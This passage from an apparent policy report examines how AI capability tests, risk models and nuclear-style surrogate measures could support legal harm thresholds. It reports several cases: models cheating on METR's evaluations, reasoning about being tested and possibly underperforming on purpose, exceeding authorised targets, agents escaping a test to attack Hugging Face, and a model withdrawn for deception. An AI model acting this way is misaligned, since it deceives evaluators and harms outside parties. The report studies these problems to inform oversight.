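- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40.
- If METR discards the attempts, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the choice among them changes how Sol compares with its competitors; at 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

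Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a test measures how much honest programming work a model can do. It makes less sense when the test measures danger, because breaking into the grading software is itself a form of hacking. But counting cheating as success can overstate what the model can do, since stealing the answer to a week-long task doesn't show that it can do a week's work.

*Every Frontier Model Cheated* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI evaluated had cheated. Any law that relied on a score would need a rule for attempts to cheat.

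The software around a model can affect its score just as much. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, shows how far a score can move, though it doesn't test any dangerous skill. Evaluators connect a model to the games through a program called a harness, which controls what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, while its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

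Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness (TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap was still very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that similar changes tripled Sol's score.

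### What this would do to a fixed legal cut-off

None of the American acts sets a pass mark for a test. Suppose a legislature had done so and had written only the name of the test and a number into the law:

| Model and test | Imaginary cut-off | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 40 hours | 11.3 hours, if cheating is failure | 71 or over 270 hours, under the other two rules |
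| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 80% | 62.7%, standard harness | 99.9%, second harness |
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | Half of attempts | 3 of 10, earlier checkpoint | 6 of 10, later checkpoint |

In the first two rows, a company could comply with the wording of the law by choosing a favourable method, without changing its model. In the third row, one product name covers two versions with different results. An adequate rule would have to specify the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating.

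A legislature could require the standard harness for everyone so that regulators can compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which is why ARC Prize uses it. An attacker, however, will use whatever software works best, so the higher score is usually more relevant to a law about danger.

But the highest known score can rise after a company releases a model. If Astra scored 62.7% in May, an outside programmer could publish a better harness in July that raises the score past an 80% cut-off without changing the model's weights.

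The European Code requires a safety margin, which helps with small differences. But a margin of five percentage points, as in the earlier virology example, would not cover the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores.

The same weakness affects the Code's rule for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. A company that tested the older model with excellent software and the new one with basic software might find the new model scored no higher. The comparison is useful only if the company tests both models in the same way and tries equally hard to bring out what each can do.

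### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might act differently. It could deliberately score below its real level on a test of ability, or follow rules during a test of conduct that it would break elsewhere.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found Sol's misconduct partly reassuring, because the model cheated so openly that OpenAI would probably have noticed more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It also cautioned the public against treating its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

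After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to behave better, but a model that recognised the test could also have scored 0%, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Monitoring records from ordinary use would help, because the model would have less reason to think that someone was testing it.

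### Safeguards on or off

Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, and AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Those results show what an attacker might get by stealing a model or finding a reliable way past its safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can get from the public version.

Tests run with safeguards on apply to the model as customers use it, but their scores combine how much the model knows with how often it refuses. A model that knows 80% of the answers but refuses half the questions at random would score 40%, the same as a model that knows 40% and refuses nothing. The first model would be much more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in one task, where they scored refusals by unassisted models as zero.

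Safeguards can also be weaker in practice than a developer expects. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. The participants were working on test questions, and some had experience evaluating AI models, so a beginner making an openly violent request might have had more trouble.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer must test a model with its safeguards on or off. A thorough assessment would do both, with the safeguards off to measure the model's ability and on to measure how much protection they add. A company that publishes only the score with safeguards on could make a very capable model look weak.

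### Do high scores overstate the danger?

In biology, the scores of 2025 overstated how much models could help beginners in the lab. Models that outscored most virologists produced no measurable improvement in the trial's main outcome. The pooled estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, which makes very large effects unlikely for those users and models. Someone who knew only the benchmark results could easily have expected more, as most of the forecasters did before the trial.

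That finding can't simply be applied to the models of late 2026. The trial's participants used systems that companies have since replaced several times, couldn't study outside the sessions, and had only four hours of training in how to use AI, while a serious attacker could practise for a year. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

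Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis is the best available reason to think that uplift has grown, but it doesn't measure that growth. In November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future studies. Until someone runs such a trial, a developer that cites the 2025 trial to show that its latest model is safe is relying on old evidence.

The argument that scores overstate danger has weakened faster in cyber. AISI's doubts in April were about defended networks, but by December models had defeated a network with considerably stronger defences. Weak testing may also understate what models can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of the computing budget, and it expects larger budgets or better supporting software to raise the results on Zero Energy. The main unanswered question is how well a model would do against a security team that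 notices the attack and fights back.

A researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which a company subject to the heavier duties in SB 53 could afford. Time is a greater difficulty than cost, because four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial and the results appeared six months after it ended.

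Under that proposal, a company would release a model based on its benchmark scores and tighten the safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. The trial's author accepts that this works only if the company can still change or withdraw the model and a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

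## From real-world effect to expected deaths and dollars

A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if the risk is one disaster in 10,000 years, but not if it is one in ten years. A laboratory trial can't determine which risk a company faces, because it doesn't measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many victims a successful attack would have. Someone has to estimate those quantities and combine them to connect uplift with the harm floor.

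### The basic risk model

The simplest risk model multiplies three numbers:

Floor-crossing events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success exceeds the floor

Suppose 10 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and 30% of successful attacks kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. (All three figures are invented.) The expected rate of attacks that harm more than 50 people this way is 10 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year, or one every 333 years on average.

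An AI model could raise any of the three numbers. More people may try if they expect to succeed, each attempt may be more likely to work, and a successful attacker may do more damage. The trial of laboratory beginners bears only on the chance that an attempt works. Its pooled estimate of uplift was about 1.4 times per task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

If the attack consists of one such task, the rate rises to 0.0042. If it requires the attacker to complete five steps and AI helps equally with each, the multiplier is 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4.

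| Uplift at each step | Number of steps | Overall multiplier | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.0042 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.016 |
| 0.74, lower end of the interval | 5 | 0.22 | 0.0007 |
| 2.62, upper end of the interval | 5 | 123 | 0.37 |

The last two results differ by a factor of more than 500. At the lower end, AI would cut the attack's frequency by more than three quarters. At the upper end, the chance of at least one such disaster in any given year would be about 31%.

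This calculation is not a forecast, because it uses invented inputs and assumes that real attackers resemble the trial's participants, that each step resembles a laboratory task, and that AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the severity of a success. It also assumes full correlation between the steps, meaning that if the true uplift is low at one step, it is equally low at the other four. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 0.004 to 0.06. Full correlation fits this case better because all five figures come from one estimate, so if the trial overstated the effect on a typical task, that error would recur at every step.

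The example also depends on how hard each step is. A 0.1% chance over five equal steps means about a 25% chance at each, which leaves room for a 2.62-fold increase. But suppose attackers already have a 90% chance at each of four steps and almost always fail at the fifth. Even perfect help with the four easy steps would raise the overall chance by only about half. Adding a 2.62-fold increase at the hard step would bring the total multiplier to about 4, not 123. An analyst therefore has to know where attackers fail before multiplying the increases at each step.

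### Why an average number of deaths is not enough

The third number in the formula depends on how severity varies between attacks, so average severity is not enough to calculate it. For example, two kinds of attack might each kill 40 people on average and injure nobody else. If one kills between 35 and 45 people every time, it never exceeds the floor. If the other kills 4,000 people in 1% of cases and nobody in the rest, it exceeds the floor 1% of the time.

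Expected deaths per year are the yearly rate of an event multiplied by the average number of people it kills. The largest outcomes can account for most of the total. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills. Most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

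The chance of crossing the harm floor and the expected number of deaths can rank dangers in opposite orders. An attack that kills 60 people once in ten years causes six expected deaths a year. An epidemic that kills a million people once in 10,000 years causes 100. The attack is a thousand times more likely to cross the floor in a given year, but the epidemic causes over 16 times as many deaths on average. A developer that tracked only floor-crossing events would put its effort into preventing the attack.

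### A risk model for epidemics

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built the most detailed published example of this kind of calculation for biology discussed here. He limited it to individuals and groups of up to five people who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He multiplied six quantities:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
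2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could do it in practice without someone stopping them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

He drew his inputs from historical cases, comparisons with other rare crimes, interviews and a survey. He then imagined a future AI system that adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a controlled trial. The system would also help them write attack plans that national security experts judge satisfactory.

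| Righetti's estimate | Without the AI system | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| People able to make one in practice | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti considers them much less likely to try.

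Righetti also assumes that the AI system would double the share of non-specialists who try, since people may be more willing to attempt something that looks achievable. No capability test measures this share, but it greatly affects the estimate. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to about 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share of them who try, to one in a million. Raising both took the figure above 100,000.

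The expected deaths are also medians of many simulated results. Multiplying his 0.15% yearly chance by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, more than his median of 2,000. A few enormous outcomes pull the average above the median, and someone weighing the cost of a safeguard would usually want the average.

Righetti valued each of the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million, a figure that the US government's emergency agency uses in cost-benefit analysis, for a total of about $100 billion a year. He concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose, because he compares a yearly average with a definition that most naturally describes the harm from an actual event.

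Converting deaths into dollars does not help with SB 53, because the statistical value of a life is not damage to property and the victims would count under the casualty test anyway. Righetti's cut-off of 10,000 deaths is a more serious mismatch. It is about 200 times the legal floor, so an attack that killed 600 people would not count as an epidemic in his calculation. He puts the yearly chance of an attack, whether or not it starts an epidemic, at about 1% without the AI system. The chance of crossing the legal floor by this route would therefore be between 0.15% and 1%.

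Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the calculation and gave their own figures. Their median estimate was that the AI system would raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates in a draft before giving their own, which makes their agreement with those estimates weaker evidence. On some inputs, two reviewers' intervals did not overlap.

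### Asking forecasters what a virology score means

Righetti starts from an imagined trial result. The most direct attempt to start from a test score is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

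Most participants expected no model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3, already available in April 2025, had done it.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that 1.5% is not the specialists' current estimate of the risk. Months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists about 2028. The respondents' median was again 0.3%, although they were also told to count outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion.

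The two groups differed, and some people in the second may not have known about o3. Another explanation is that people overestimate how much a condition matters when they are asked to suppose it. A specialist who hears "suppose AI matches the best virologists" may imagine that much else has changed too. When the condition comes true and little else seems different, the same specialist may not raise the estimate. The fivefold increase is therefore a poor basis for converting virology scores into deaths.

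Parry and colleagues also asked how a laboratory trial would change people's minds. They questioned 65 of the 77 respondents again after the real trial had found no significant uplift. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered hypothetical results. If a new trial found that 25% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% of those without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half the beginners with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus only slightly more than doubled the forecast.

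An increase this small makes sense if beginners' attacks are only part of the danger. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and experts can attack as well. If beginners accounted for a third of a 0.3% risk and became five times as likely to succeed, the total would be 0.7%, which matches the median answer. With a tenfold increase it would be 1.2%, close to the other answer. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with laboratory skill limiting only some of the dangers.

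The median virologist's forecast was less accurate than the median superforecaster's. The virologist predicted that 40% of the trial's AI group would complete the core tasks and the superforecaster predicted 16%, while the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small enough that chance could explain much of this. Still, virologists may find it hard to imagine how beginners would perform, which is what a risk model needs to estimate.

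### Turning hacking scores into damage

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to do the same for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) focused on one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group has to create and deploy working malware. They told security experts that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with help from an AI model, based on the hardest exercise the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The five exercises had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

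The experts judged that the models of early 2025 raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. In the basic risk model, the latter is an uplift of 1.6 to 2.6 times at one step. The number of attackers, the damage and the other steps still have to be estimated.

Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them. The remaining five split by discussion group. On the fourth exercise, the three in one group settled on 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both chose 33%. The first group thought a capable model would help criminals a lot because many have limited skills. The second thought that tidy, isolated exercises have little to do with the messy work of running an attack.

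This is the same disagreement as the one over virology questions and laboratory work. Expressing it as percentages showed its size but did not resolve it. The two groups talked separately and had only about five minutes for each exercise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later SaferAI paper, treats a direct mapping from capability to risk as desirable and uses expert judgement as an intermediate step, so expert judgement supplies the link between score and harm that the tests lack.

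In late 2025 the organisation extended the method to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each with four inputs: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and asked experts how likely an attacker was to complete each step after completing the one before. A computer then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

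Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. In one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to consider up to 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed. For the other scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

The results suggest that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower.

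Eight of the nine results thus depend on an estimator that gave far lower estimates in the only available comparison. It is also awkward to rely on an AI model to judge how dangerous AI models are, although nothing in the study suggests that the model deliberately understated the danger. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

In the simulations based on human estimates, the average loss was above the middle half of the results because a few very expensive outcomes raised it. Losses in a typical year would therefore be much lower than the average.

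Even exact figures would not show whether SB 53's threshold was met. All nine scenarios involve people using AI to attack, but the act's cyberattack provision covers only attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The studies also add up economic losses over a year, while the act counts property damage from a single incident.

### Working backwards from harm to uplift

A developer can also run the calculation in reverse, starting with the most harm it would accept and solving for the uplift that would cause it. In the invented example, the rate without AI was 0.003 events a year. If the developer will accept no more than 0.01 events a year, a model may multiply the rate by up to 3.3. That figure could serve as the pass mark in an uplift trial.

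The pass mark is only as accurate as the estimate of the risk without AI. If there are 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the starting rate is 0.009 and the permitted multiple falls to 1.1. A model with the same trial result, twofold uplift, would pass at 10 attempts a year but fail at 30.

The developer must also measure the right kind of multiple. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an uplift trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

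This design measures the quality of a written plan, not the chance of carrying it out. Suppose the average grade doubled from 30% to 60%. If every plan still contains an error that would stop the project, the chance of success hasn't changed. If the model had instead corrected those errors, the chance might have much more than doubled. In either case, it would be a mistake to use the ratio of grades in the formula as a ratio of probabilities.

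Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*), without treating its evidence on the model as conclusive. This is reasonable when the uplift is uncertain and the risk without AI is even more uncertain.

### The inputs nobody knows well

Rare events provide almost no feedback on estimates of their probability. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of ten years without one. If the yearly chance is five times higher, at 1.5%, there is still an 86% chance. A decade without an epidemic would hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates, and AI models change in far less time.

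The number of attackers is nearly as hard to check. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin, a poison, in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year had such intentions, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Police don't have to disclose the plots they foil, and nobody records most abandoned plots.

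Undercounting attempts distorts the result only when the success rate comes from a different source. If both come from the same historical record, the missing attempts cancel out, because 30 times as many attempts with the same number of successes would mean each attempt was 30 times less likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, however, the share of people able to make a virus comes mainly from judgements about laboratory skill, so a large undercount of people willing to try would make his estimate of the risk too low.

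His methods for estimating willingness to try gave very different answers. Comparison with past attempts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, while comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested 0.1. Some survey answers were so high that he suspected people had misread the question. He settled on 0.03, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3, so this input alone can change the group's estimated attack rate by a factor of 100.

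The disagreement extends to the final estimates. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of participants put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% (one outbreak in 20,000 years) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% (one in 100 years) or more. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial result and each other's forecasts. Learning probably explains some of the narrowing, but people also move towards a group's opinion when they have no better information.

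Defenders make every term in the formula harder to estimate. Participants in SaferAI's malware exercise asked what level of defence they should assume, and that assumption could easily affect the result more than the uplift does. If AI makes attackers five times as likely to get through today's defences, but defenders use AI to block three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the net increase is 25%. Some defenders would also benefit more than others. A large bank might end up safer than before, while a small hospital with nobody to install the fixes would face the full fivefold increase.

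In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists thought defences could cancel most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Even then, the estimate dropped to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. A risk estimate therefore has very little meaning without a list of the defences it assumes.

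Loss of control is the hardest case to estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues call such scenarios unprecedented by definition. An analyst can count break-ins and poisonings, but no AI model has escaped and killed 50 people, and it isn't clear what should count as an attempt. One option is to count every task an AI agent carries out as an attempt.

Suppose a company has monitored a million agent tasks without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below about three in a million per task. If the company's customers run 100 million tasks a year, a risk at that limit would mean about 300 disasters a year. The true risk is surely far lower, but a million tasks without a disaster aren't enough to establish that.

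The July attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can escape a test and attack an outside company. An analyst could use such events to estimate how often models escape, but would still have to rely entirely on judgement to estimate how often an escape leads to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### False precision

Some critics of quantified risk object that the numbers look more certain than they are. A figure such as 1.05% looks like a measurement, but the interval around it runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. The web summary of Righetti's work, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the increase as 0.1% to 0.6% and the damage as $120 billion, while the full report gives 0.15% to 1% and $100 billion. These differences are trivial compared with the uncertainty, but a reporter or a speaker at a committee hearing would probably quote one of the numbers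 and leave out the interval.

A false figure can also do harm that a vague one can't. A company could choose the lowest defensible value for each of six inputs, document every step, and arrive at a risk hundreds of times lower than someone else's estimate. An outsider would need the inputs, and some expertise in each, to recognize that the company had chosen low values throughout.

Supporters reply that decisions about safeguards imply an estimate even when nobody calculates one. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the invented rate of 0.003 events a year. It would prevent 0.0015 events a year, so it pays for itself only if an event costs more than about $13 billion. A company that rejects the safeguard has acted as if the harm were smaller or rarer than that. Similarly, a developer that tightens security when a model scores 40% on a virology test, but not when it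 scores 30%, is acting as if the difference justifies the expense. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people find the part they disagree with, as happened with the two groups in the malware study.

The reply is right that every threshold has consequences for risk, but its supporters sometimes overstate what this proves. A decision implies only that the risk is above or below some level. A developer could also set a threshold at 40% simply because it thinks stronger models should have stronger safeguards, with no view on the number of deaths. It would be wrong to attribute a precise forecast to that developer, but fair to ask why it chose 40% rather than 60%.

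A range is often enough for a decision, because the company doesn't need to refine the inputs if the answer is the same throughout. In the worked example, the answer changes within the range. At the upper end, 0.37 events a year, the $20 million safeguard would be worth buying even if each event cost only $110 million. At the lower end, 0.0007 events a year, each event would have to cost about $60 billion. More evidence on uplift would therefore be valuable. In the meantime, the company should probably buy the safeguard if it could accept wasting $20 million but not failing to prevent a massacre.

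This makes the calculations more useful for comparing safeguards than for applying the legal definition. Two safeguards face the same unknown number of attackers, so an error in that number affects both and largely cancels out. The error does matter when a developer has to decide whether a risk above the harm floor is "foreseeable and material", and SB 53 sets no percentage to compare the result with. The same trial could produce an estimate of 0.0007 events a year or one of 0.37, and a lawyer could defend calling the first immaterial but could hardly do so for the second.

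## Measurable stand-ins for harm

Nuclear and aviation regulators also guard against disasters too rare to count, but they have linked those disasters to quantities an engineer can check. These surrogate measures stand in for harms the regulators can't measure directly.

### Nuclear power: from deaths to damaged fuel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two numerical safety goals for reactors. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes.

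*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the NRC's safety goals to the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC issued a first version in 1983, evaluated it and adopted the final goals in 1986. Many industry commenters wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The percentage was a policy choice, much like California's threshold of 50 casualties, but engineers could work backwards from it to a property of the reactor.

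They do this through two earlier stages of an accident. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. A large early release means that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. With invented inputs, the calculation for prompt deaths runs as follows:

1. Other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, so 0.1% of that risk is 5 in 10 million.
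2. A large early release would kill 2% of the people nearby. To meet the goal, such releases must happen no more than once in 40,000 years.
3. One in ten core damage accidents would lead to such a release, so core damage must happen no more than once in 4,000 years.

An engineer can compare the last figure with a plant's design. Suppose the plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has two backup systems, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the backups fail independently, the core overheats once in 100,000 years, well within the limit. But if a flood that disables both backups comes once in 2,000 years, the plant no longer meets the limit. This danger is real, since the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the backup generators.

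The NRC's policy statement was not a regulation. According to Travers, it mainly influenced the guidelines staff use to decide whether to require changes at existing plants.

The goals also differ from a harm floor because they cap each person's risk, regardless of how many people live nearby. A reactor near 50,000 people could meet them as easily as one near 500, although an accident at the first could kill a hundred times as many. SB 53 instead fixes the number of victims and leaves the probability open.

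### Aviation: one failure in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks designers of large aircraft to make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on how to meet its safety rules, no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Engineers can apply this test without knowing how many passengers are aboard.

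"Extremely improbable" usually means, in numerical terms, no more than one failure per billion flight hours. In the derivation given by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, aircraft systems caused about 10% of serious accidents, and it seemed reasonable to expect new designs to have no more than one serious accident from this cause per ten million hours. Together, these figures imply an overall rate of about one serious accident per million hours.

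Nobody could check an aircraft against that target without first analysing all its systems together. Analysts therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in Sassofia's account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness makes the same division. It adds that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the result to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

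If analysts had assumed 1,000 failure conditions, the limit would be one in ten billion. The guess was still useful because the team designing the brakes could work to a target without waiting for the team designing the autopilot.

No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate failure rates instead. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. The current circular, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has separate parts on this kind of calculation and on justifying its assumptions and data. The 1988 version also warned that a single protective design technique is seldom adequate.

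### What AI has and lacks

Both derivations start from a list of ways a machine can fail. Analysts can make a similar list for AI, including stolen weights, evaded safeguards and escape from a test environment. They can't be as confident that it is complete, because new abilities, which developers don't always foresee, keep adding to it.

Some data on failures are available. AI agents carry out so many tasks that a company could soon measure how often they ignore an instruction. Failures that depend on an opponent are much harder to measure. Unlike a cooling pump, a criminal looks for a way around the backup system, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

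AI models also change too fast to build up long safety records. An airliner type can fly for decades, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authorised task, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A good safety record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to its successor.

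The fourth difference is that the NRC can refuse to license a reactor and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but the American state laws on frontier AI give no official similar power over a model.

None of this rules out surrogate measures for AI. The nuclear industry had been running commercial reactors for decades before it had numerical safety goals. The proposals for AI differ in what someone would measure and in how much use they would still have for the harm floor:

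| Proposal | What someone would measure | Use for the harm floor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds based on risk | The test score at which estimated risk reaches a set limit | Supplies the size of the harm, but not the acceptable probability |
| Shared limits on perplexity | How well a model predicts text, alongside other tests | None |
| Safety cases | The evidence behind each step of an argument | Could define what "safe enough" means |
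| Near-miss reports | Escapes, deception and blocked attacks, per task | Could help officials rank the reports |
| Independent verifiers under SB 813 | Whatever each verifier proposes and the state accepts | Only if the verifier checks compliance with SB 53 |

### Capability thresholds based on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. Companies would still base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates were not reliable enough. The researchers thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limit.

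This is close to the nuclear method. SB 53 already specifies a size of harm, so California would have to add a probability. Suppose the state allowed a model to add no more than one event above the floor per 1,000 years. In the earlier invented example, the rate without AI was 0.003 events a year, so the model could raise it to 0.004, an uplift of about 1.3. If trials showed that models scoring below 50% on a virology test stayed under that uplift, 50% could become the capability threshold.

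It is hard to run trials precise enough to show whether uplift is within the permitted range. A trial the size of the 2025 laboratory trial could not distinguish a permitted uplift of 1.3 from a forbidden uplift of 2. Later models by Righetti (epidemics) and SaferAI (cyberattacks) cover other steps between test scores and harm, but their estimates also have wide ranges.

Advocates can reply that a developer could publish the calculation and change its threshold when a better trial becomes available. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not yet to put the result in a statute.

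### A single score for all models

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that don't depend on a risk estimate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a lower figure means better predictions.

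OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the actual next token rose from about 37% to 45%.

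An engineer could not infer from that rise of eight percentage points that hacking skills would appear, and Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Unlike core damage, which is a stage on the way to deaths from radiation, good text prediction is not a stage in any particular attack. Perplexity is more like the existing compute thresholds in that respect.

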